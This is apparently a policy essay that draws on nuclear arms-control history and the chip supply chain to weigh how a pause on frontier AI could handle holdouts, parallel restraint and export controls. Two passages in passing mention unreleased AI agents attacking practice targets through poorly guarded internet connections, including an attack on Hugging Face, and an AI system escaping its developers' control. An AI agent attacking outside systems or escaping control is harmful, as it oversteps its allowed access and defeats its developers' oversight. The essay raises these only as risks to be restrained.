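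Even before the treaty takes effect, signing it legally obliges a state to respect its central purpose, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*. The treaty's monitoring network is already running and detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. But inspectors can't visit a suspected test site until all 44 required states have ratified, according to VCDNP (2026), a disarmament research centre in Vienna. The holdouts have therefore done more to block inspections than to prevent restraint in testing.

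Each holdout also gives the others an excuse. The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, and when Russia withdrew its ratification, Vladimir Putin presented the move as matching the American position. Russia remains a signatory and says it won't test first.

Trump put this restraint in doubt on 29 October 2025 by ordering the Pentagon to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests nuclear weapons. People disagreed about whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile tests, and statements by his vice president and defence secretary didn't settle this. A few days later, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

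Resuming full nuclear tests would probably harm the United States. Experts quoted in Losey (2025) expected other countries to follow and catch up. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 tests and China 45, so China would learn more from new ones. A joint halt to testing therefore favours the country that is ahead, as a joint AI pause would.

On 24 September 2026 the Russian Foreign Ministry called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium. It promised countermeasures if the United States or another signatory tested, the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk reported. North Korea hasn't signed, so the warning doesn't cover its tests. The European Leadership Network (2025) fears that even one test could start an arms race. That is plausible if a major power tests, but North Korea's six tests did not lead the major powers to resume testing.

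### China and the end of the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. China never joined and went on to build a large force of such missiles. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that the treaty would have banned more than 90 per cent of China's land-based missiles if China had been a party.

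In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. When Trump announced in October 2018 that he would leave the treaty, he complained both about Russia's violation and that China was free to build such missiles. The formal notice of withdrawal cited Russia's violation. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, and 16 days later the United States tested a missile that the treaty had banned. In 2024 the US Army took a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines, close to China.

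It is hard to say which complaint mattered more. Barack Obama's administration knew about both problems and stayed in the treaty. But in 2011, three years before the public accusation against Russia, John Bolton argued that the United States should either bring in outsiders such as China or leave, and by 2018 he was Trump's national security adviser. China alone probably would not have made the United States leave, but it made leaving more attractive because new missiles would be useful in Asia as well as against Russia.

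Russia had made a similar complaint in 2007, when Putin objected that other countries were building missiles that Russia could not have. The United States and Russia invited all other countries to join the treaty that year, but none did.

Outsiders also contributed to the end of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences. When the United States left in 2002, George W. Bush said the treaty stood in the way of defending Americans against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles, as Finke recounts. A pause by the United States and China alone could likewise suit both countries and still end because a third began to catch up.

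### What made a holdout tolerable or fatal?

How far a holdout lags behind the members depends partly on what they give up. In 1963 the United States was far ahead of China, and it kept improving its weapons through underground tests. Under the INF Treaty, the United States gave up a whole class of missile, so having any missiles in that class put China ahead. An AI pause would fall between these cases. The members would keep their existing models but stop improving them, so a holdout could eventually overtake the members.

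The members also need to know what the holdout could do with its gains. French tests didn't threaten the United States. Early Chinese tests couldn't remove the United States' ability to retaliate, although China's medium-range missiles could hit American bases in Asia. A holdout that is further behind usually poses less of a threat to members, but an ally like France can catch up without alarming them.

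A holdout state can stop a treaty from taking effect only if the treaty requires that state's ratification. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty could take effect without France and China, while the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by every state that negotiators thought might matter. This contrast supports requiring only a few states to ratify an AI treaty before it takes effect.

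### Does the comparison hold for AI?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Critics of the comparison object that AI has many civilian uses, private companies develop it, software is hard to detect and the technology changes quickly. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because researchers can learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

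Other papers draw more directly on nuclear arms control. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts the NPT and its inspectors among the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls nuclear policy a satisfactory template, but argues that arms control for AI can't yet be achieved safely.

The clearest difference between nuclear and AI holdouts is how far they lag behind the leader. China tested its first bomb 19 years after the United States, but its AI models are only about seven months behind. On that measure, China today is more like the Soviet Union in 1963, which had to be in the treaty, than like China in 1963. France and India are much further behind in AI, so they are closer to the holdouts that Kennedy could tolerate.

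Members of an AI pause would also need to react faster. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. But he assumes that China has signed and that the countries outside are much weaker. If China stayed out, and the members needed six months to restart training as in the earlier example, they would have to give notice ten months before China caught up. The deadline for notice would fall four months into the pause if China moved at half the frontier's old pace, and three months before the pause began if China kept up the full pace.

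An AI pause would be harder for its members to sustain than the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests because private companies develop AI. The test ban did not take away any large industry's main source of growth. An AI pause would, so the paused companies would press their governments to let them resume. But a holdout's companies need customers and chips from abroad, so outsiders can put more pressure on them than on a military weapons laboratory.

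Software is also much easier to spread than a bomb. Pakistan needed years to enrich uranium even with stolen designs, while anyone with enough chips can run a published model within days. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who support controls on chips, accept that releasing model weights has no direct nuclear parallel. They add that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. Baker, another defender of the comparison, thinks verification could still be manageable if inspectors focused on the chips. Such inspections would help members check one another and perhaps estimate a holdout's progress, but they wouldn't prevent a holdout from publishing a model.

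People disagree most about the value of being first. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but the Soviet Union still caught up. Nuclear weapons are valuable even to the second country that gets them, because a small arsenal can deter a much stronger country. If the first superintelligent system could disable every rival's weapons, being second might be worth nothing, and no member could safely let a holdout get close to building one. If AI stayed well short of that, Kennedy's argument would still apply, because a country with better models would have to fear nuclear retaliation.

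Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what makes AI stable. Even then, a close copy of the NPT would limit the number of holdouts by having other countries give up their frontier programmes, but it would let the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, keep theirs.

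Kennedy was also judging what other powers might do with their weapons on purpose. Fallout from Chinese tests reached the United States, but the harm was limited enough for Americans to tolerate. An AI system that escaped its developers' control might do far more damage, even if the country that built it was too weak to threaten anyone deliberately.

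## Can rivals restrain themselves in parallel without a treaty?

Most nuclear treaties took years to negotiate, and a holdout or a reluctant parliament could then block them. A government can instead cut back on its own and invite its rival to do the same. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with their short-range nuclear weapons in 1991 and 1992, through announcements called the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. Other such offers have failed, usually because the rival still valued what it would have had to give up.

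### Bush, Gorbachev and Yeltsin

Tactical nuclear weapons, which include artillery shells, short-range missiles, mines and depth charges, are for use in battle. In 1991 the United States had nearly 5,000 of them overseas, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. Estimates of the whole Soviet tactical arsenal ranged from 12,000 to nearly 21,700.

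On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would bring home and destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft in "normal circumstances", which left it free to put them back in a crisis. Bush said he would do this whatever Moscow did, but invited the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to take similar steps. Susan Koch, a former American official, notes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992* that only two of his proposals needed a Soviet response, one for talks and one for a formal agreement, which became the START II treaty. Moscow and America's closest allies heard about the plan only hours before the speech.

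Gorbachev replied on 5 October. He promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, mines and warheads for tactical missiles, and to remove tactical weapons from surface ships and multipurpose submarines. Warheads for air-defence missiles would go into central storage, and the Soviet Union would destroy some of them.

Bush announced further cuts on 28 January 1992, this time mainly to long-range forces. He ended production of the B-2 bomber at 20 aircraft and cancelled a small mobile missile. The next day Boris Yeltsin, whose Russian government had inherited the Soviet arsenal, confirmed Gorbachev's promises. He added that Russia would eliminate a third of its sea-based tactical weapons, half of its air-defence warheads and half of its air-launched tactical weapons. He would act on the other half of the air-launched weapons only if the United States took a matching step. The United States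 kept some of its own bombs in Europe, where 150 to 200 remained in 2016.

### How much did each side give up?

On 2 July 1992, President Bush reported that the American withdrawals were complete (Bush 1992, *Statement on the United States Nuclear Weapons Initiative*). The United States destroyed about 2,000 ground-launched shells and missile warheads, finishing in 2003. Its stock of tactical weapons had fallen below 1,000 by the mid-1990s.

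On the Soviet side, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised in December 1991 to send all the tactical weapons on their territory to Russia by 1 July 1992, and all three did so. NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, estimates that the initiatives took perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons out of service, the deepest cut in nuclear arsenals so far.

That total is very uncertain, because estimates of the Soviet arsenal range from 12,000 to 21,700 weapons. Russia said in 2018 that it had cut its tactical weapons by 75 per cent, which would have left between 3,000 and about 5,400. Yet the Arms Control Association put the Russian stock at only about 1,850 in 2017. These figures are inconsistent unless the last one leaves out weapons that Russia had retired but not yet dismantled.

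### Why it worked so quickly

The United States and the Soviet Union took nine years to negotiate START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons they signed in July 1991. It took effect in December 1994, more than two years after the United States finished withdrawing its tactical nuclear weapons.

Tactical weapons had lost most of their military value by then. NATO had kept them in Europe to stop a Soviet invasion, but Bush said in his September speech that a surprise invasion was no longer a realistic threat (text from the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library). American short-range missiles in western Germany could reach little except newly democratic Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany, which was now part of the same NATO country.

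The weapons had also become dangerous to keep, because hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991 and thousands of small nuclear weapons were in republics about to become independent. Bush wanted Moscow to collect them while it still could, and an American withdrawal made it easier for Gorbachev to order a Soviet one. Neither leader needed ratification, since each could give orders to his own armed forces.

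Bush therefore preferred to give up most of these weapons whatever Gorbachev did. In a prisoner's dilemma he would have done better to keep them, and in an assurance game he would have needed some confidence that Gorbachev would follow. The initiatives are good evidence that rivals can quickly discard what they no longer want, but much weaker evidence that rivals can jointly give up something both still want, as a pause on frontier AI would require.

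### The cost of having no inspectors

The speeches didn't define terms such as "eliminate", and nobody had the right to inspect. In 2007 a Russian general said his country had cut its tactical weapons by 60 per cent in missile defence, 50 per cent in the air force and 30 per cent on nuclear submarines. These figures come close to what Yeltsin promised, but other governments could not check them.

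The main dispute was over the ground forces' nuclear warheads, all of which Russia had promised to eliminate. In 2020 the US government concluded that Russia had broken this promise by keeping warheads for short-range missiles such as the Iskander. Two years later, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, an American report found Russia in compliance with the initiatives. Neither government had agreed to any verification that could settle the matter, so American officials relied mainly on their own intelligence.

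Demanding inspections might have prevented the initiatives, since both militaries would have had to open warships and warhead stores to their rival. But the lack of verification still causes problems. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, in Arms Control Today, reports that in February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, called Russia's larger tactical arsenal an "intolerable disadvantage" for the United States. He was explaining why Washington wanted something better than the last treaty on long-range weapons.

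### What GRIT asks of the first mover

In 1962, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a strategy for this kind of parallel restraint, which he called GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction. According to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, GRIT addresses a problem that arises as a conflict intensifies, when each side's image of the other becomes more stereotyped and its judgement more rigid. An offer to negotiate then looks like a trick, but a concession that the other side can see is harder to dismiss.

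In Osgood's strategy, the first mover first announces that it wants to reduce tension and will take a series of small steps. It names each step in advance, invites the rival to respond in kind, and carries the step out on schedule even if the rival promises nothing in return. Each step should be easy for the rival to check and too small to weaken the first mover's ability to defend itself. If the rival responds in kind, the next step can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the first mover retaliates in proportion and then offers another small step.

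Pausing in short steps limits what the first mover can lose. Suppose a company would lose 100 units by pausing alone for ten months. If it pauses for one month at a time and resumes when its rival doesn't respond, it risks only about 10 in the first month, so it needs much less confidence in its rival to begin. But small steps don't remove the temptation to cheat in a prisoner's dilemma, because a rival could match nine of them and race during the tenth.

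GRIT also requires political patience. A leader has to keep making concessions for some time without any response, while opponents at home complain that the rival is giving nothing in return.

John F. Kennedy's conduct in 1963 is the usual example. In June he announced that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests, and eight weeks later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. His gesture probably helped, but the governments had been discussing a ban for years, and both superpowers had just finished large series of tests. Bush's initiatives fit the theory only partly. He announced his steps without waiting for a reply, but the first one was enormous.

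### The test moratorium that Washington didn't match

Gorbachev had tried something closer to GRIT six years earlier. He stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and offered to keep the halt in place if the United States also stopped testing. He extended the halt several times and in 1986 allowed American scientists to set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site.

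The United States carried out more than 20 nuclear tests while the Soviet Union paused its own. Ronald Reagan's administration argued that it needed the tests to keep its weapons reliable and modern, that it couldn't adequately verify a ban, and that the Soviet Union had hurried through a series of tests just before stopping. The United States held its first test of 1987 on 3 February, and the Soviet Union resumed testing within a month.

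The Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing was easy to observe and to reverse, but Washington didn't follow because it wanted to keep testing. According to *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021), Moscow declared another moratorium in 1991, and this time the United States stopped testing in 1992 and France and China stopped in 1996. The Cold War had ended by then, so new warhead designs mattered less. Congress forced the American halt on President Bush by attaching it to a spending bill.

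### Russia's offer on New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Sputnik's *The New START Treaty* (2026) gives the Russian account of the suspension. The treaty was due to expire on 5 February 2026, and in September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same.

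His condition was far more precise than the European Union's conditional climate offer, and the United States could have met it by doing nothing. That July, Donald Trump had also shown interest in keeping the limits, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). But he let the treaty lapse. The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* quotes him calling it a "badly negotiated deal" that was "being grossly violated".

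Reports differ on what the two governments did next:

- Axios reported on the day the treaty expired that they were close to a deal to keep observing it.
- Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.
- On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, said "I know of no such agreement" when someone asked whether the two sides were quietly keeping to the limits, according to RFE/RL.
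- Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said after the expiry that Moscow would respect the limits as long as Washington did, according to the Antiwar.com report *State Department Official*.

Both countries might still be below the limits. Satellites can count missile silos and submarines, but they can't easily show how many warheads each missile carries. Inspections could show this, but Putin's offer did not restore them.

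China was a large part of Washington's objection. Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) reports that the United States wanted a new framework including China, which refused to join while its arsenal was so much smaller. DiNanno (2026) told the Senate in March that China had used the period of American and Russian limits to expand its arsenal at an unprecedented pace. A parallel AI pause by two leading companies would face the same objection if a third company kept training.

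The Congressional Research Service reports that Washington has since proposed working groups among the five nuclear powers recognised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Such a statement is much weaker than the numerical limits that the two largest nuclear powers let expire.

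### What Biden and Xi said about nuclear command

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Peru on 16 November 2024 that humans must stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both the American and Chinese accounts of the meeting included this commitment. Congress adopted a similar policy in its defence law for 2025, and the Trump administration reaffirmed it in May 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*. The American commitment has therefore survived a change of president, unlike many arms-control promises.

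The statement probably required little sacrifice from either country, because no leader wants to hand a machine the power to start a nuclear war. It also doesn't define human control. A president with six minutes to accept or reject an AI system's recommendation is formally in control. Neither country can inspect the other's command systems to find out how much the humans decide.

### Parallel steps by AI companies

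Frontier training is closer to nuclear testing in 1985 than to tactical nuclear weapons in 1991. Companies and governments still expect to gain from it, so they have a reason to continue if a rival stops. But some AI activities may already do the companies more harm than good, such as letting unreleased agents attack practice targets when the agents' connection to the internet is poorly guarded. After the attack on Hugging Face, every laboratory had its own reasons to restrict such work, so companies might well do so in parallel.

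Anthropic and OpenAI provided a small example of parallel restraint in September 2026, when both promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic went first and asked for nothing in return, as Osgood recommended, and OpenAI, its closest rival, followed without a contract.

It is less clear how far either company has carried out its promise. To judge that, outsiders would need to know who the evaluators are, when they started, which models and training runs they can examine, and whether they can publish criticism without the company's permission. Under the White House Accord, both companies must also hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Doing so would not by itself fulfil the September promises, because an auditor could check a company's internal controls without the access an employee has.

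Companies that invite rivals to match a costlier step also take a legal risk. American antitrust law generally allows a company to copy a competitor's decision independently, but an invitation to act together can be illegal even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of using a public call with investors to invite its only real competitor to end a price war, and Valassis settled. An executive who publicly offers to stop training if a competitor does could face a similar accusation, even though the aim would be safety rather than higher prices. Governments can make such offers to each other without this risk.

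### A first step that a rival could see

A government that wanted to try GRIT with AI would need a step that its rival could observe and that it could undo if nothing came back. Most of the obvious candidates fail one of these tests:

| Step | Could a rival observe it? | Could the state reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to start no frontier training run for 90 days | Not without inspectors | Yes |
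| Admit outside evaluators to companies | Only through what they publish | Yes |
| Publish a method for making AI safer | Yes | No |
| Switch off one large AI data centre for 90 days | Largely, by satellite | Yes |

Switching off a data centre is the most promising form of restraint without a treaty. Infrared satellite images can help show whether a large site is giving off heat, though not whether its chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors could confirm the shutdown by reading the electricity meter, without seeing any models. A government would announce the site and dates in advance, invite its rival to shut down a comparable site, and turn its own chips back on if the rival didn't.

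A president could begin by idling a government-owned supercomputer, which would avoid the legal fight that an order to private companies would cause. Suppose the supercomputer has the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving them idle for 90 days would cost about $430 million. That is a lot to spend on a gesture that would affect only about 0.7 per cent of American compute.

If China shut down the same number of chips, it would lose about 5 per cent of its compute, so Beijing could reasonably call the exchange unfair. Shutting down an equal share of its compute would involve only about 14,000 chips. China would also have to choose a site that was already running, because its chip shortage would otherwise make it easy to offer an empty building.

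Such a small shutdown wouldn't slow frontier AI, since developers could train elsewhere. A Chinese response also wouldn't show that Beijing was ready to halt frontier training, because it would have given up so little. Washington would learn more by proposing larger shutdowns, but each government would then gain more by secretly moving the work to another site. They would therefore need inspectors at the sites still running as well as those that had stopped.

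## Could a coalition in the chip supply chain impose a pause on outsiders?

Rivals can ignore another country's decision to pause. The countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines might have more leverage, because they could refuse to supply a state that kept training AI models. No country makes leading AI chips entirely by itself, and one or two companies have almost the whole market for some steps of production. But refusing to sell wouldn't remove the chips a country already has, and a coalition would find it much harder to restrain the United States than China.

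### Who controls each step?

Nvidia and other American companies design most AI chips but don't manufacture them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all the most advanced ones using lithography, which uses light to pattern circuits on silicon. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly) and advanced packaging to join the parts.

The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Three academics writing in Mint note that ASML depends on one German firm, Zeiss, for its mirrors. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can also make fairly advanced chips if a factory exposes each layer several times, but this costs more and causes more errors.

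| Step | Main suppliers | Governments that could block sales | Effect on an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML, with Zeiss mirrors | Netherlands, Germany, United States | New factories stall, and working ones decline without parts and servicing |
| Other equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan | Much the same |
| Fabrication | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel behind | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | New chips stop within months |
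| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | New AI chips stop when stocks run out |
| Design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | United States | Factories can still make existing designs |
| Refined rare earths | Mostly Chinese companies | China | Equipment makers run short of magnets and other parts |

Refusing to sell memory or packaging would target AI most precisely. In 2025 the four designers in the table used about 90 per cent of the world's supply of each, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic chips, according to estimates cited in *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation. Blocking all advanced logic chips would also cut off phones and laptops.

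Lithography machines are the easiest to track. ASML says it knows where all 340 of its EUV machines are and that none is in China, according to La Tercera's *China y el nuevo hito en la carrera por el dominio*. By contrast, there are millions of AI chips, and smugglers have taken hundreds of thousands into China. Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* notes that a 180-ton lithography machine is much harder to smuggle than a graphics card.

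### What would a cut-off stop?

Deliveries would stop quickly, but installed chips would keep working for years. The statistician William Fithian estimates in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. If each chip was as powerful as 2.5 H100s, roughly the ratio for Nvidia's recent chips, the run used the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s.

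China already has enough chips for a run of that size. ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* estimates that in October 2026 China had about a million H100-equivalents in chips of its own design, and that Chinese companies could rent nearly another million in Southeast Asia. China also has imported and smuggled Nvidia chips. If a coalition ended the rentals and left China with 2 million H100-equivalents, it could still do a run like Astra's, which would take an eighth of them, but not one ten times as large, which would need 2.5 million.

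Better training methods would gradually undo this limit. If China could put a million H100-equivalents into a single run, it could match the larger run once new methods had cut the compute required by 60 per cent. That would take about 11 months if the compute requirement halved every eight months, as it did between 2012 and 2023, or about 32 months if progress were a third as fast. New chips from Huawei would shorten the wait.

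Cutting off lithography machines would take much longer to have an effect. China has been importing roughly 90 immersion machines a year, the most advanced kind of deep ultraviolet (DUV) machine. Nick Brown, who runs a think tank and wants to end these sales, told ChinaTalk's podcast that if the sales continue, China could approach or reach parity with the United States in making AI chips within a decade. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would restrict sales and servicing. Brown hopes such restrictions would preserve the American advantage into the 2030s, but they would do little to enforce a pause that began next year.

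The LessWrong post *AI breakout time* borrows a term from nuclear diplomacy, where breakout time is how long a state would need to make enough material for a bomb. In AI, it would be how long an outsider would need to get from the capability level at which others paused to a dangerous one. The post argues that pausing at a higher level leaves less time, because better models speed up the development of their successors. Chip controls take years to work, so a coalition that relies on them has good reason to act early.

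### Have export controls held China back?

The United States has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019 and restricted sales of other chipmaking equipment and advanced AI chips in October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands adopted similar equipment controls in 2023, and Chinese factories bought heavily while they still could. China accounted for 41 per cent of ASML's revenue from lithography systems in 2024 and 33 per cent in 2025, according to Hardwareluxx's *China-Exporte*. Allies can coordinate under American pressure, but the target has time to stock up while they negotiate.

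The US government has also repeatedly changed its rules on which chips can be sold to China. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the Biden administration's rules, but the Trump administration blocked its sale and then allowed it again (Phenomenal World, 2025). In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped refusing licences for the more powerful H200 by default and began deciding case by case. It capped shipments to China at half the volume sold in the United States. Beijing discouraged companies from buying the chip, so the new rule probably mattered less than its critics feared.

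The November rule on overseas data centres closed a larger gap. *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, who told AFP that the chip rules and American defences against distillation together amounted to a "total lockdown" in the short term. The restrictions have hardly affected Chinese firms that only build applications on existing models. But Nvidia told its partners to temporarily stop shipping AI servers to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, Hardwareluxx reports, so the November rule also hurt customers with no ties to China.

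ChinaTalk estimates that the United States has more than 30 million H100-equivalents, at least ten times as many as China, even counting rented and imported chips.

Controls don't explain all of that difference, though. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April that Chinese laboratories are short of money as well as chips. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025. If other Chinese companies are in a similar position, they would have much less compute than their American rivals even without the controls.

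The effect on models has been much smaller. Chinese developers have stayed about seven months behind on average since 2023, and no leading Chinese laboratory has had to stop training. The controls may have kept them from catching up, but nobody can measure this directly. The past three years may also understate what controls can do, because until November Chinese companies could still rent the chips they couldn't buy.

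China has meanwhile made some progress on its own lithography. By September 2025 its largest chipmaker, SMIC, was testing a DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, a company linked to Huawei. Kauno diena's *Smuko JAV technologijų milžinių akcijos* relays a report by The Information that Yuliangsheng is now producing DUV machines. Former ASML engineers also completed a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen in 2025. That December, Reuters reported that the machine had not yet made working chips, and that people close to the project thought 2030 a more realistic date than the official target of 2028.

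Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that outsiders will get round any single control. It recommends combining limits on training compute with identity checks on cloud customers and restrictions on how people use the models. China did switch from buying chips to renting them, so the advice is sound, but each added control requires more countries to cooperate.

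### A pause built into the chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Governments would register the chips already in use, monitor them and gradually retire them. People could still use AI, and companies could still sell it.

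Such a chip is possible because training, unlike running a model, requires thousands of chips to exchange changes to the weights at high speed. A chip with a model's weights permanently built in can run that model but can't train it.

The Canadian company Taalas has already built such a chip. Its HC1 contains a small version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging, according to AI Central's *Hardwired*. Leading models are far larger. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 1.56 terabytes, compared with about 4 gigabytes for the small Llama at four bits per parameter, so a model of Kimi's size would need nearly 400 HC1 chips.

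AMD agreed in August to buy Taalas. Analysts quoted in Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* doubt that many businesses want a chip that becomes useless when its model goes out of date. Three of the people who proposed the hardwired pause reply in Mint that a pause would make these chips more attractive, since new models would replace old ones more slowly.

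That depends on everyone pausing. If China kept releasing better models, the members would own vast numbers of chips that could run only old models. They would also have trouble correcting a dangerous fault in a model, since Taalas can alter the model during manufacture but not after the chip has left the factory. The HC1 accepts small add-ons that adapt its model, which might fix some faults, but an owner could also load one that no regulator had approved.

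Inspectors would have to check that new chips couldn't be used to train models. Cerebras's chips, for example, are known for running models very fast, but customers can also train models on them.

The length of the pause causes a bigger problem. If the compute needed for a given capability halved only every two years, a run that took 100,000 chips at the start would take about 3,000 after ten years. By then inspectors would need to have found almost every old chip. Mint acknowledges that better algorithms would make cheating easier to hide, and that the pause might fail if the census of existing chips isn't complete enough. Fithian is fairly optimistic about the census, because companies declare expensive equipment to the tax authorities.

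The tools for checking that a registered chip isn't training are unfinished. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a last resort in which states switch their chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. A shutdown would be much easier to verify, but it would end the income from existing models, which the hardwired pause is meant to protect.

None of this would force a superpower to stop. Fithian and his co-author Wesley Holliday propose a solution only to an assurance game, in which the United States and China both want to pause as long as each can verify that the other has paused. Fithian thinks a superpower that refused could "be slowed down a lot", but that imposing a pause on it would be much harder than getting it to agree.

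### Could smaller countries restrain the United States?

The controls on China work because the United States leads them. If it were the holdout, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would have to act against the country that protects them. The United States keeps troops in Japan and South Korea, supplies most of Taiwan's imported weapons, and is the strongest member of NATO, to which the Netherlands belongs. TSMC also gets roughly three-quarters of its revenue from North American customers.

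These countries would take a large risk for a modest result. With 30 million H100-equivalents already installed, American developers could do a run ten times the size of Astra's on a twelfth of their country's chips. An embargo wouldn't end production immediately either, because TSMC and Intel both make advanced chips in Arizona. Washington could also retaliate within the same supply chain, since ASML's EUV light sources come from its subsidiary in San Diego and chip designers around the world use American software.

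Alex Amadori and colleagues nevertheless proposed a coalition of this kind in *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Middle powers, meaning influential countries other than the United States and China, would start the coalition. They would check one another's compliance, restrict trade with states that pursued superintelligence, and increase the pressure as more countries joined. Starting small is sensible, but a coalition without the Netherlands, Taiwan or South Korea would have little to withhold, and those three would have the most to lose by joining.

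*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, questions whether any single regulator can control the capital, fear and expertise that drive the AI race. A few governments come closer to controlling chips than any other part of the race, and they could use that position to ask for less than a pause. For example, they could require every buyer of new chipmaking machines, American or Chinese, to report how many AI chips it makes and who receives them. These records would make a later pause easier to verify. Washington might still object, but it would have less reason to punish its allies for requiring reports than for imposing an embargo.

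### What made countries join the Montreal Protocol?

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals is the most encouraging precedent for pressure on outsiders. Its members banned imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members, later banned exports to them, and restricted imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out lost customers and supplies. In 1990 the members also created a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, and China and India joined within about two years.

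The protocol let members trade with a non-member that could show it was following the rules. American chip controls have no such exception, so China would not get more chips by pausing. A coalition that wanted a pause, and not just a permanent lead, would have to promise supplies in return. It could sell inference-only chips to any country that stopped frontier training, whether or not that country had signed an agreement.

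But joining the Montreal Protocol was fairly cheap. Chemical companies were already developing substitutes, and the largest producers and consumers took part from the start. A country that wants a more capable AI model has no substitute for one. If China or the United States stayed outside an AI pause, members would have to restrict trade with one of the world's two largest economies.

### Retaliation and a separate supply chain

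China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths and has shown it is willing to restrict them. It announced sweeping export controls in October 2025, days after Washington had extended its own restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, and each government suspended its new measures for a year, which meant Beijing had forced the United States to retreat on an export rule. ChinaTalk's podcast discussed whether restricting lithography gradually would be less likely to provoke another rare-earths crisis, but that would also give Chinese factories time to stock up again.

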